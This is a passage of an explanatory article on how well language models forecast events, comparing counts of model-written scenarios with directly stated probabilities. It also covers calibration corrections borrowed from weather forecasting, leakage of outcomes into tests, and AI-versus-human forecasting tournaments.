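Five awards are too few to measure calibration, but the stories sometimes heavily favoured people who lost. J. K. Simmons won best supporting actor in 83% of GPT-3.5's stories and Olivia Colman won best actress in 69%, but neither won in reality. Each story also covered a single evening, so it didn't have to trace how events would lead from September 2021 to a particular winner. The results show that counting can pick out a favourite, but not whether it would work as well with longer scenarios.

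The choice of narrator also changed the results. In another part of the study, the models wrote speeches in which someone looks back on a year of monthly inflation and unemployment figures. When GPT-4 wrote a lecture by an unnamed economics professor, the range of inflation figures included the real figure in only four months. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the US central bank, the figures covered a wider range and were more accurate.

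### Stories compared with direct questions

Later tests measured how a story affects the probability a model states, by having the model state it inside a story or after imagining one. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The direct prompt told the model to weigh evidence and past frequencies before giving a probability. The story prompt asked for a film script, set just after the question's closing date, in which the forecasting experts Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened and say what probability their own models had given it. Each model answered each question five times with each prompt.

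The table gives Brier scores for four of the models, using the median of the five answers.

| Model | Direct, 334 questions | Script, 334 questions | Direct, 130 questions | Script, 130 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

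The script made 11 of the 12 models less accurate on the larger set of 334 questions and 10 of them less accurate on the smaller set of 130. Lu took more care over leaks than most. All the models' training data ended before the questions opened, and both prompts contained the same news summaries. For the larger set, the software searched for news afterwards and filtered it by publication date, which can let through articles that were updated later. For the smaller set, it collected the news on the day each question opened. The direct scores were similar on both sets, so leaked news probably had little effect.

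It is less clear that the story caused the difference. The script had to be under 150 words, which left little room for reasoning, and the prompt described the experts as "NEVER wrong on any topic". A model that assigns an event a 70% chance has no good way to follow that instruction, because if the event happens in its script, experts who are never wrong should have been nearly certain of it. Yet the two Claude models were underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. Counting how many scripts ended in "yes" would have been a better test of scenario counting, but with five scripts per question the count would have been very rough.

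*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* changed fewer things at a time. It compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a percentage, on 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ended in July 2024 or earlier. Several prompts involved some kind of imagining.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average forecast |
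|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 45.3% |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 46.9% |
| Hypothetical scenarios | −0.007 | 44.4% |
| Simulated debate | −0.003 | 46.2% |
| Simulated dialogue | +0.009 | 46.0% |

None of these changes in the Brier score was statistically significant. For the hypothetical scenarios, the data are compatible with anything from an improvement of about 0.017 to a slight worsening. Unlike Carroll's students, the models didn't expect events more after imagining scenarios. But their prompt told them to imagine the event both happening and not happening, which is more like the two explanations in Hirt and Markman's experiment.

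All the models in these tests are now out of date. Newer ones might write stories that match the real probabilities more closely, but they might equally have just become better storytellers.

### Stories in which too little happens

Scenarios could also err in the opposite direction, by staying too close to the present. People build imagined futures largely from memories. *Episodic representation* cites a study in which participants linked 90% of the details in their imagined futures to at least one memory. In 1962 Robert Kates found that people who manage flood risks tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst they need to worry about.

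Pham and Cunningham's inflation stories seem to show this difference in a language model. In eight of the months, only outliers among the 100 speeches GPT-4 wrote for Powell matched the real inflation rate. When the prompt added that Russia had invaded Ukraine and that the West was leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas, the typical figure was even lower and less accurate. GPT-4's unemployment figures, by contrast, followed the real decline over the year. A model that continues recent patterns can do well while they last, but it may extend a trend too far. One year of American data can't show how common either mistake is.

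*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) reports what may look like stronger evidence that models tend to predict that nothing will happen. The researchers asked Google's PaLM 2, whose training data ended in July 2022, about 78 events on which Google employees were trading in an internal prediction market. The model gave an average probability of 25%, compared with 33% in the market. Its Brier score was slightly better than the market's (0.122 against 0.133), mainly because most of the events didn't happen. When the researchers gave equal weight to events that happened and events that didn't, the market did better.

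The researchers then reversed each question, for example by asking whether a candidate would fail to become president. A model that was biased only toward predicting no change would have given these reversed events an average of 75%. PaLM 2 gave them 60%, so the two averages added up to only about 86% rather than 100%. It evidently tended to give low probabilities however the question was worded. Subtracting the reversed forecasts from 100% and averaging the results with the original forecasts cancels much of this bias and gives 32.5%, almost the same as the market. On these questions, then, the model had no clear tendency to predict less change than people did.

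PaLM 2 consistently gave higher forecasts when asked to write a rationale first. This resembles the way people judge an outcome more likely after explaining it, although the model was free to give reasons against the event as well as for it.

A set of scenarios might contain too many sudden events that make good plots, such as strikes and resignations, and too few gradual changes, such as prices creeping up over years until inflation is twice what anyone expected. These errors can cancel out in an average, so a forecaster would have to check sudden events and gradual changes separately.

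## Ways to widen the scenarios and correct the counts

Forecasters can deal with these errors before the count by changing how the model writes its scenarios so that the endings vary more. They can also adjust the share after the count, based on how earlier forecasts turned out. Extra variety improves a forecast only if it moves the shares toward the right odds.

### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to get more variety is to raise the temperature. But an increase can damage a long text even when it is far too small to balance GPT-4o's lopsided one-word answers. If each token in a 1,000-token scenario has a 0.01% chance of being nonsense, about 10% of scenarios will contain some nonsense. If a higher temperature raises that chance to 0.1%, about 63% will.

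Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured this trade-off on a task small enough for them to calculate the probabilities exactly. They asked Olmo 3 7B for two, three or four random digits and worked out the probability of every possible string at different temperatures. Higher temperatures made the rarer strings more likely, but shifted even more probability to replies that weren't strings of digits. The trade-off was worse for longer strings.

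Raising the temperature also changes odds that were already correct. Suppose a model correctly gives a dock strike a 5% chance but is overconfident in giving growth 99%. A temperature of 2 lowers growth to 91% but raises the strike to 19%. In a test on 20 survey questions, Jang and colleagues found that a temperature of 1.5 reduced the distance between the model's answers and the public's by only 0.015, while varying the prompts reduced it by 0.112.

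### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed changing the request instead. Its prompt tells the model to "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" and then gives the task, such as telling a joke about coffee. Six such calls produce 30 jokes. In one variant the model reasons before it answers, and in another it produces its sets of five over several turns of one conversation.

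The proposed explanation is that a model with mode collapse gives the most typical reply to any request. For a single joke, that is one particular joke, but for several jokes with their probabilities, it is a varied set, which may resemble the distribution the model learned before post-training.

They tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, all since replaced by newer models. The table gives the average variety of meaning on a scale from 0 to 100.

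| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per call | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A plain list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning, then five with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Most of the gain from the standard version came from asking for a list. Adding probabilities accounted for about a third of the gain on poems, 40% on stories and a tenth on jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates that the method recovers about two-thirds of a base model's variety.

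In one of the paper's experiments, models played people being urged to donate to charity, and the researchers compared the simulated donations with those in 200 real conversations. With verbalized sampling, GPT-4.1 matched the real amounts about as well as a small model fine-tuned on such conversations. At each turn, the software chose one of several candidate replies, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities. Both methods could balance variety and quality well, so the benefit didn't depend entirely on those probabilities.

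A forecaster has to decide how to use those numbers. Suppose one call returns five futures for the British economy with probabilities of 35%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and growth beats 0.6% in the first and fourth. Counting the futures equally gives 2/5, or 40%. Adding the probabilities of those two gives 45%, but all five add up to only 90%, so the answer could be anywhere between 45% and 55%, depending on the futures left out. The missing share can be large. In the paper's illustration, the probabilities of five coffee jokes add up to only 62%.

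The prompt can also ask only for responses with probabilities below some threshold, such as 10%. This increases variety further, which suits a writer who wants an unusual story, but it would remove the most likely futures before a forecaster counts them.

Later evaluations of verbalized sampling have been less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left the method out of its main experiments because it did about as well as a plain list, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, a plain list covered 93% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 87%. With a small Llama model, the plain list covered 92% and verbalized sampling 94%.

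Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, also found that plain lists often produced more variety, using newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8. They suggest they got this result because they tuned the list length and generated far more replies per prompt than earlier studies. *Creative Priming* (2026) tested a version that tells the model to pick from the less likely end of its distribution. This lowered a judge model's quality score from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4 and from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano.

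These comparisons measured variety and quality, not whether the stated probabilities were right. Jang and colleagues compared the method's output with real frequencies on their 100 survey questions. It was neither significantly more nor less accurate than asking once for the share of people who would give each answer. For a yes-or-no forecast, verbalized sampling may therefore be a longer way of asking for a probability.

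### Base models and further training

Such prompts are less necessary with a base model, because its answers usually vary more and, when short, reflect its uncertainty better. But base models don't reliably follow instructions, such as to end every scenario with the official growth figure, and the strongest models are generally available only after post-training. A forecaster who wants better sampling may therefore have to use a model that is weaker at economics.

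Fine-tuning can restore the right amount of variety when there are enough human answers to train on. It can also lower quality less than prompting does. On one set of story prompts, Xu and colleagues found that verbalized sampling, a prompting method, gave Qwen2.5 7B about the same variety as their training method (42 and 41, respectively) but lower quality (42 and 51).

Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for a group of answers as a whole instead of for each answer separately, though they haven't tried this. For forecasts, Ferro's corrected version of the Brier score would be a natural reward.

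### Dividing the future by its drivers

Geng and colleagues get variety from random choices made by software instead of from the model's own probabilities. The model first names the decisions that will shape a text, such as a story's setting and narrator. It lists several options for the first decision, and the software picks one at random. The model then lists options for the second decision given that choice, and so on, before writing the text. With 256 replies per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, this method produced seven times as much variety as ordinary sampling. The method also improves as models get better at following instructions, whereas ordinary sampling often becomes less varied.

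The software gives every option the same chance, which would be a mistake in a forecast. If the options are "dock strike" and "no dock strike", half the scenarios will contain a strike. A forecaster needs to weight the options by how likely they are.

Operations researchers, who plan things like power supply under uncertainty, already do this with scenario trees. *Regret-Based Scenario-Tree Construction for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Deterministic Constraints* (2026) describes trees in which each branch has a probability conditional on the branches before it, and the probabilities of all the nodes at any one stage add up to one. Forecasters have used the idea too. According to FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer built grids at the RAND think tank in 1966 that showed how each future event would change the probability of the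 others. Experts had to fill in the grids by hand, which limited their use.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the Bank of England will raise interest rates by December, and thinks the answer depends mainly on oil prices and wages. The model gives a 30% chance that oil will be above $100 a barrel in September. It gives a 60% chance of fast wage growth if oil is above $100 and a 40% chance if it isn't. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the weights of the four branches. The model then writes 50 scenarios for each branch, using a prompt that states what has happened to oil and wages in that branch.

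| Branch | Weight | Scenarios with a rate rise | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil above $100, fast wage growth | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 40 of 50 | 0.144 |
| Oil above $100, slow wage growth | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 20 of 50 | 0.048 |
| Oil at or below $100, fast wage growth | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 30 of 50 | 0.168 |
| Oil at or below $100, slow wage growth | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 5 of 50 | 0.042 |
| Total | 1.00 | 95 of 200 | 0.402 |

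The forecast is the weighted sum

$$\hat{p} = \sum_b w_b\,\hat{q}_b,$$

where $w_b$ is the weight of branch $b$ and $\hat{q}_b$ is the share of its scenarios that contain a rate rise. This gives 40%. A simple count of 95 in 200 would give 47.5%, because it treats four unequally likely branches as equal.

Branching reduces the counting noise a little, from a standard error of 3.5 percentage points with 200 ordinary scenarios to 2.9. It helps more with rare events, because a war with a 2% chance can be given 50 scenarios of its own instead of appearing in about four of 200.

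It is less clear how to choose the drivers. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* tested whether models can name the factual questions on which their own forecasts will disagree. For 59 basketball games, the model read the scouting reports its forecasts would use, but the questions it named matched the real disagreements less often than random shuffles of the two lists did. In a forecast of whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, the model named the company's cash reserves, but its forecasts differed on how much weight to give a rival airline's recent bankruptcy. The paper also cites a benchmark that scores a model by how far the answer to its chosen question moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 bits for a baseline that picks the resolution time at random.

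At least some of the drivers should come from people or from past cases. Drivers can also be found by writing some ordinary scenarios first and branching where they diverge, but this would miss any driver on which all the scenarios share the same wrong assumption. If oil is cheap in all 200 scenarios, for example, reading them won't reveal a disagreement about oil, even though the forecast may need a branch there.

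### What branches add to a stated probability

A sceptic could object that the model has stated three probabilities instead of one, and if those are unreliable, multiplying several of them won't make them better. Suppose the model moves every probability a fifth of the way toward 50%, so that 30% becomes 34% and 60% becomes 58%. With the same counts within branches, the weighted forecast becomes 42%, and a direct answer with the same fault would also be 42%.

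The objection is stronger if the scenarios have collapsed. If the model always writes the likelier ending, rates rise in every scenario of the first and third branches and in none of the others. The forecast is then 0.18 + 0.28 = 46%. This is far better than the 0% from unbranched scenarios, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the stated weights. The stories only show which ending is likelier in each branch, which the forecaster could have learned with four short questions.

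The best argument for splitting a question into smaller ones is that the smaller ones may be easier to answer. A model might be able to predict how central banks react to expensive oil but not to combine that with the chance of expensive oil. Bosse and colleagues found that splitting forecasting questions into subquestions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. But splitting the questions also added research effort, which may explain some of the improvement, and the forecasts used stated probabilities throughout rather than counts.

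FutureSearch, the forecasting company where Bosse and colleagues work, reports smaller gains from adjusting forecasts to agree with shared drivers and related forecasts. On questions that had already resolved, the adjustment improved the forecasts of all nine AI agents the company tested, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. Most questions had no related ones to compare with. Where the adjustment changed forecasts, the average gain was about 0.005. None of these results comes from counting scenarios within branches.

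Branches also make a forecast easier to question, update and score, even if the first forecast is no more accurate. Someone who thinks expensive oil has a 50% chance can change that one number and get 47% instead of 40%. A forecaster could replace the model's weight with a figure from the options market or the past frequency of similar price rises. In September, when the oil price is known, two of the branches drop out. The weights can also be scored then, whereas a bare forecast of 40% can't be scored until December.

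### How weather forecasters found and corrected the same fault

Weather forecasters have much more experience with counts that produce overconfident forecasts. They run a simulation repeatedly with slightly different starting conditions or equations, and call the set of runs an ensemble. *Post-processing multi-ensemble temperature and precipitation forecasts through an Exchangeable Gamma Normal model* (2018) explains that the runs generally differ from one another less than they should.

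Forecasters detect this with a rank histogram. Suppose ten runs predict the day's highest wind speed. The ten predictions, sorted from lowest to highest, leave 11 places where the measured speed could fall: below all ten, in one of the nine gaps between them, or above all ten. If the real wind behaves like one more run, each place is equally likely. The forecaster counts how often the measured speed falls in each place over many days and plots the counts.

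A good ensemble produces a flat histogram. If the runs are too similar, the measured speed falls outside all of them too often, and the histogram is U-shaped. If the runs vary too much, the measured speed falls in the middle too often, and the histogram is dome-shaped. *GenCast* notes that this reading assumes the forecasts have little overall bias. If an ensemble always predicts too much wind, the measurements pile up in the lowest places instead.

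The error can be large. *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015) examined a year of 50-run forecasts by the European weather centre ECMWF, made one day ahead for 228 German weather stations. The measured wind should have fallen within the range of the runs 49/51 of the time, or 96%, but it did so only 43% of the time. If all 50 runs put the wind between 8 and 11 metres per second and it reached 13, the raw count would have given a zero chance of wind above 12.

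Other ensembles had the same fault to different degrees. In *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting using Bayesian model averaging with truncated normal components* (2013), the range of an 11-run ensemble contained the measured wind 61% of the time, when it should have been 83%. For the rainfall ensemble in *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024), the rank histogram was compatible with a flat one at only 6% of locations.

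Forecasters correct these errors with statistical post-processing. One common method uses past forecasts and measurements to fit a probability curve, with its centre based on the average of the runs and its width based on their spread. Suppose the runs for tomorrow's temperature average 20°C with a standard deviation of 1°C. Similar past forecasts were half a degree too warm on average, and their errors had a standard deviation of 2°C. The corrected forecast is a bell curve centred on 19.5°C with a standard deviation of 2°C, which raises the chance of more than 22°C from about 2% to 11%.

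Another method, Bayesian model averaging, places a small curve around each run and adds the curves together. Either method can give a sensible probability to an event that happened in none of the runs, because it takes into account how close the runs came.

Corrections don't always help. *Area-covering postprocessing of ensemble precipitation forecasts using topographical and seasonal conditions* (2019) tested a version of its correction that uses the raw ensemble in some months, mostly in summer and autumn. The forecasts from this version were still too narrow, but much less so than the raw ones.

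A forecaster could draw the same histogram for language-model scenarios that end with a number, such as the growth rate. With ten scenarios for each of several hundred economic figures, the real figure should fall within their range about 82% of the time. But a flat histogram wouldn't prove that the scenarios were good. Random draws from past growth figures could produce one without using any current news, and scenarios that are too narrow on some topics and too varied on others could look roughly flat overall.

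Yes-or-no events have no ranks, so forecasters plot how often events happened after each forecast probability. Counting only a few scenarios is enough to produce overconfidence, which also shows up on this plot. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) warns that this effect is strongest when the weather is hard to predict. A forecaster who counts only ten scenarios per question should allow for it before attributing the overconfidence to the model.

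### Fitting a correction to past questions

For yes-or-no forecasts, a standard correction adjusts the log-odds, the logarithm of the event's probability divided by the probability that it won't happen:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}.$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the raw share and $p'$ is the corrected forecast. The forecaster chooses $a$ and $b$ to give the best logarithmic score on questions whose answers are known. A value of $b$ below 1 pulls forecasts toward the middle, while $a$ shifts all of them up or down.

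Some possible distortions in the scenarios are exactly of this form. If a model squares the odds, so that a belief of 70% becomes a count of 84%, setting $b$ to 0.5 restores the 70%. If a model is three times as likely to write down a future when the event happens in it, a true chance of 30% becomes a count of 56%. Subtracting the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, from the log-odds restores the 30%.

One pair of numbers can't fix errors that differ between questions. If a model writes about sudden events too often and gradual changes too rarely, a single $a$ could end up near zero and correct neither error. Separate curves for the two kinds of question would help, but each would be fitted to fewer past questions. A curve that can bend in several places would also need more past questions to fit well. The forecaster should also test any curve on questions not used to fit it, because a curve fitted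 to 50 questions may mostly reflect chance outcomes in those questions.

### When every scenario has the same ending

This correction fails when the count is 0 or 200 out of 200, because the log-odds are then infinite. Pseudocounts make them finite but don't supply the missing information. Suppose $b$ is 0.5, $a$ is zero, and the forecaster adds 0.5 to both the number of scenarios with the event and the number without it. A count of 0 in 200 then gives a forecast of 4.8%, and a count of 0 in 2,000 gives 1.6%. If the model always writes the more likely ending, the forecast falls by two-thirds even though the extra scenarios add no information.

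A better approach is to check how often past events happened when all the scenarios agreed, and use that rate as the forecast. Suppose true chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the model always writes the likelier outcome. Events with a count of 100% will then happen 75% of the time. Replacing every 100% with 75% and every 0% with 25% improves the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.1875, compared with 0.167 for faithful counts. This removes the overconfidence, but events with true chances of 55% and 95% still get the same forecast of 75%.

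Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, shows that when two probabilities produce the same observation, no curve can tell them apart, however much data the forecaster has.

The figures in the scenarios may still be more useful than the marks. If growth beats 0.6% in all 200, the forecaster can check whether it is usually 0.7% or usually 1.5%. Growth of 0.7% suggests a less certain outcome, and a correction like the weather forecasters' could use that difference. This only works if the figures carry information, and a model that always writes the same ending might also always write the same figure.

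### Why past world events teach less than past weather

The German wind data contain 83,220 forecasts from one year. They provide less information than 83,220 independent forecasts would, because a single storm affects many stations on the same day. But they still cover hundreds of days on which the same variables follow the same physical laws, so a correction learned on one windy day is likely to apply to another.

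World events rarely repeat so neatly. Bosse and colleagues' system started from 2,500 news articles and other texts, drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. Those questions range from court cases to hurricanes, and 121 concern diplomacy over the war in Gaza, where one agreement could settle several of them. Using 200 scenarios for each of the 1,499 questions would mean writing about 300,000, and the resulting curve might not apply to a military raid or a new kind of financial crisis.

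Corrections for language models also go out of date. When a weather centre changes its simulation, it can run the new version on old dates and compare the results with what happened. A new language model's training data may include the outcomes of last year's questions, in which case the forecaster has to wait for new questions to resolve, and by then there may be another model.

Artificial cases can partly get around this. Dixon used 520 financial scenarios in which a separate statistical model supplied the exact probabilities, so the target for each case was a full set of probabilities instead of one outcome. A forecaster could fit a curve to stories about events with known odds in the same way, but would still need real outcomes to test whether that curve also corrects stories about elections.

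### Blending counts with stated probabilities

A forecaster can also combine the count with a probability that the model states directly. Wen and Gui tested an equal blend of this kind with their branching forecasts. For any single question, the squared error of the average is

$$\left(\frac{c+s}{2}-y\right)^2 = \frac{(c-y)^2+(s-y)^2}{2} - \frac{(c-s)^2}{4},$$

where $c$ is the count, $s$ is the stated probability and $y$ is the outcome. The blend therefore never does worse than the average of the two scores, and it gains more when the two forecasts differ.

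An equal average of the count and the stated probability can still be less accurate than the better of the two. Suppose the true chance is 70%, the event happens in every scenario, and the model's stated probability is 65%. The average is 82.5%, which is 12.5 points from the true chance, while the stated probability is only 5 points away. With enough past questions, the forecaster can fit the weights instead of fixing them at one half, and a count that is almost always 0% or 100% will probably get a small weight.

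Blending the count with a stated probability helps most when the scenarios are unanimous, because the stated probability can separate cases with identical counts. If none of 200 scenarios contains a rate rise, the blended forecast will be higher with a stated probability of 20% than with one of 2%. Blending helps least when the scenarios came from weighted branches, because the weights are also stated probabilities and may contain the same mistakes.

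## How well calibrated language models are when asked for a probability directly

Asking a model for a probability takes one short reply, while counting takes a couple of hundred stories. Counting is therefore worth doing only if it forecasts better than the stated probability, or if the stories are useful for something else. Stated probabilities are also evidence of whether a model's beliefs match the real odds of events. If they are accurate, the model must have learned a lot about those odds, even if its stories don't reflect it.

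### Accuracy compared with people

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as very good human forecasters on the kinds of questions that tournaments ask. The most direct comparison comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, which puts the same questions to AI systems ("bots") and to ten professional forecasters. It selects the ten best bots on other questions, combines their forecasts, and scores this team against the professionals with

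$$100 \times \ln\frac{P_{\text{bots}}}{P_{\text{professionals}}},$$

where each $P$ is the probability a team gave to what actually happened. A negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column of the table translates each average into a yes-or-no question on which the professionals gave the actual outcome 70%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
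|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be somewhat better. In the spring tournament, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The best individual forecasters are still human, as nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring and four did in summer.

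The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) came to a similar conclusion. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench has "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as economic statistics, and "market" questions from prediction platforms. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall (one-sided p = 0.41) and ranked above their median forecast on market questions. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares them with today's systems by extrapolation, which it acknowledges grows less reliable over time.

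Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the importance of the market result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, can be answered from databases, much as dataset questions can. The top systems might also be copying market prices, as the institute's earlier work suggested GPT-4.5 had done.

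Wang and colleagues offer some evidence against the copying explanation. Their software blocked prediction-market sites, and the best agents still did about as well as Polymarket's prices on 54 questions, though that is too few questions to tell whether the agents or the market forecast better. Without web research, every model did worse than the market.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), mainly because a model can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. For one question, for example, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A forecaster could give the same research to a model that writes scenarios, so this advantage isn't specific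 to stated probabilities.

### Calibration apart from accuracy

Matching the professionals doesn't show that a bot's 70% means 70%. A standard formula, the Murphy decomposition, separates calibration from the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

To use it, one groups forecasts with similar probabilities. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's forecast and the share of its events that happened, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's share and $\bar{y}$, the share of all the events that happened, so higher is better. Uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, which depends only on the questions.

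For Cora, the overconfident forecaster in the first section's table, the formula gives 0.008 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.098. Ben has the same resolution but a reliability of zero, and Ann has zero for both.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* applied this to Claude Opus forecasts on about 1,500 Polymarket questions that resolved after June 2025. The model received only the question, without any news.

| Part of the score | Value |
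|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.193 |

A reliability of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of 11 percentage points between forecasts and frequencies. Someone acting on the forecasts would notice that error, but removing it would only lower the Brier score to 0.181. The larger weakness was low resolution. Forecasting the overall share of "yes" outcomes for every question would have scored 0.215, so the model's forecasts for individual questions were only slightly better than that baseline.

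Newer models that can search for news do better, and they differ more in calibration than in accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of about 0.173 and Claude Opus 5.5 about 0.181. Always answering 62%, the share of events that happened, would score 0.236. Across ten bins, the average gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5.

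Some of that gap is due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose 287 forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins would have an average gap of about 0.06, because each bin would hold only about 29 events. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, although the test is too small to establish it. Claude's gap is harder to attribute to chance. The measure also doesn't show the direction of the errors, so a forecaster can't tell from 0.110 alone whether to move Claude's probabilities toward or away from 50%.

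Researching the question reduced the gap for seven of the eight models that could do research. The exception, Qwen3.6-35B, became slightly more accurate, but its gap rose from 0.125 to 0.139. A model that is well calibrated on separate questions may still give inconsistent probabilities for related ones.

### When the outcome leaks into the test

Metaculus and ForecastBench collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Some researchers avoid waiting months for results by testing models on events that have already happened, but the outcome can then leak to the model in several ways.

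A model may have learned the answer to a question in training. Wang and colleagues posed all their questions as of 1 July 2026, after the training cutoffs that the providers stated or the researchers estimated. Without research, the best model had a Brier score of about 0.202. A model that remembered the answers would have scored much lower.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compared questions from before and after the end of 2024. The Claude models scored between 0.196 and 0.220 on the older questions, slightly worse than on the newer ones. Their scores would have been close to zero if they had simply remembered the outcomes. However, all four models did at least as well on heavily traded markets as on thinly traded ones among the older questions, while among the newer questions they did worse on the heavily traded markets. This pattern would fit the models remembering something about famous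 events and nothing about obscure ones.

The dividing line in that study was also too early for Claude Sonnet 4.6. About 480 of the "new" questions resolved after Sonnet 4.5's training cutoff but before Sonnet 4.6's, so Sonnet 4.6 might have seen those outcomes. It did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the new questions as a whole, but that doesn't rule out that it used some outcomes it had seen. Telling a model to ignore later knowledge doesn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites research in which models given that instruction did not forecast like models that lacked the knowledge.

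Web searches can also reveal outcomes. A page with an old address may have new text, and a search engine may rank an old article highly because of what happened later. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by combining two sources. One was an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before the forecast date, which cannot contain later events. The other was live web search, in which a separate model checked each page for later information, without seeing the question or its answer, and withheld 16% of the pages.

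The researchers had the model recheck a sample of 3,087 pages with more reasoning, and it found only 14 leaks among the pages it had previously passed. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement from research, which is better evidence that the agents were really forecasting.

Finally, questions can reveal their answers. Wang and colleagues cite a set generated from news reports, where more than 40% of the questions initially contained the answer. They also admit that people or software with access to the outcomes wrote some of their own questions.

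Scenario counts are vulnerable to leaks too, as GPT-4's Oscar stories showed once its training data included the winners.

### What averaging repeated answers adds

Most of the bots that Metaculus runs itself ask a model for a probability five times and combine the answers. Like writing more scenarios, this reduces random scatter but doesn't correct the model's own error. If an event has a true chance of 70%, and a model's answers average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a single answer adds an average of 0.02 to the best possible expected Brier score. Averaging many answers can reduce that excess to 0.01, but no lower.

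Taking the median of several forecasts from the same model can improve accuracy very little. *Future-as-Label* compared single forecasts from the open-weight model Qwen3-32B with the median of seven. Using the median lowered the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.239 on 293 Metaculus questions, but raised it from 0.243 to 0.248 on 500 questions generated from news. Calibration became slightly worse on both sets.

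Combining forecasts from different models helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, the squared errors of pairs of Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75 on the newer questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a truly surprising outcome increases every forecaster's error, but it still limits how much averaging can help.

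Adding weak forecasters can make a team worse. In the spring tournament, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse, and performance levelled off at around 50 bots. In summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Wilson also reports that teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten. Errors cancel only if they point in different directions, and many weaker bots may well make the same ones, such as missing an important piece of news.

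Asking a model for a probability directly is different from counting the scenarios it writes. Metaculus prompts the model to describe one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes", and then to give a probability. Counting those scenarios would always produce 50%. Metaculus also combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median. The median of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 is 0.7, a reasonable forecast. But if each scenario is marked 1 when it contains the event and 0 when it doesn't, and three out of five contain it, the median is 1, a forecast of 100%.

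### Training on what happened

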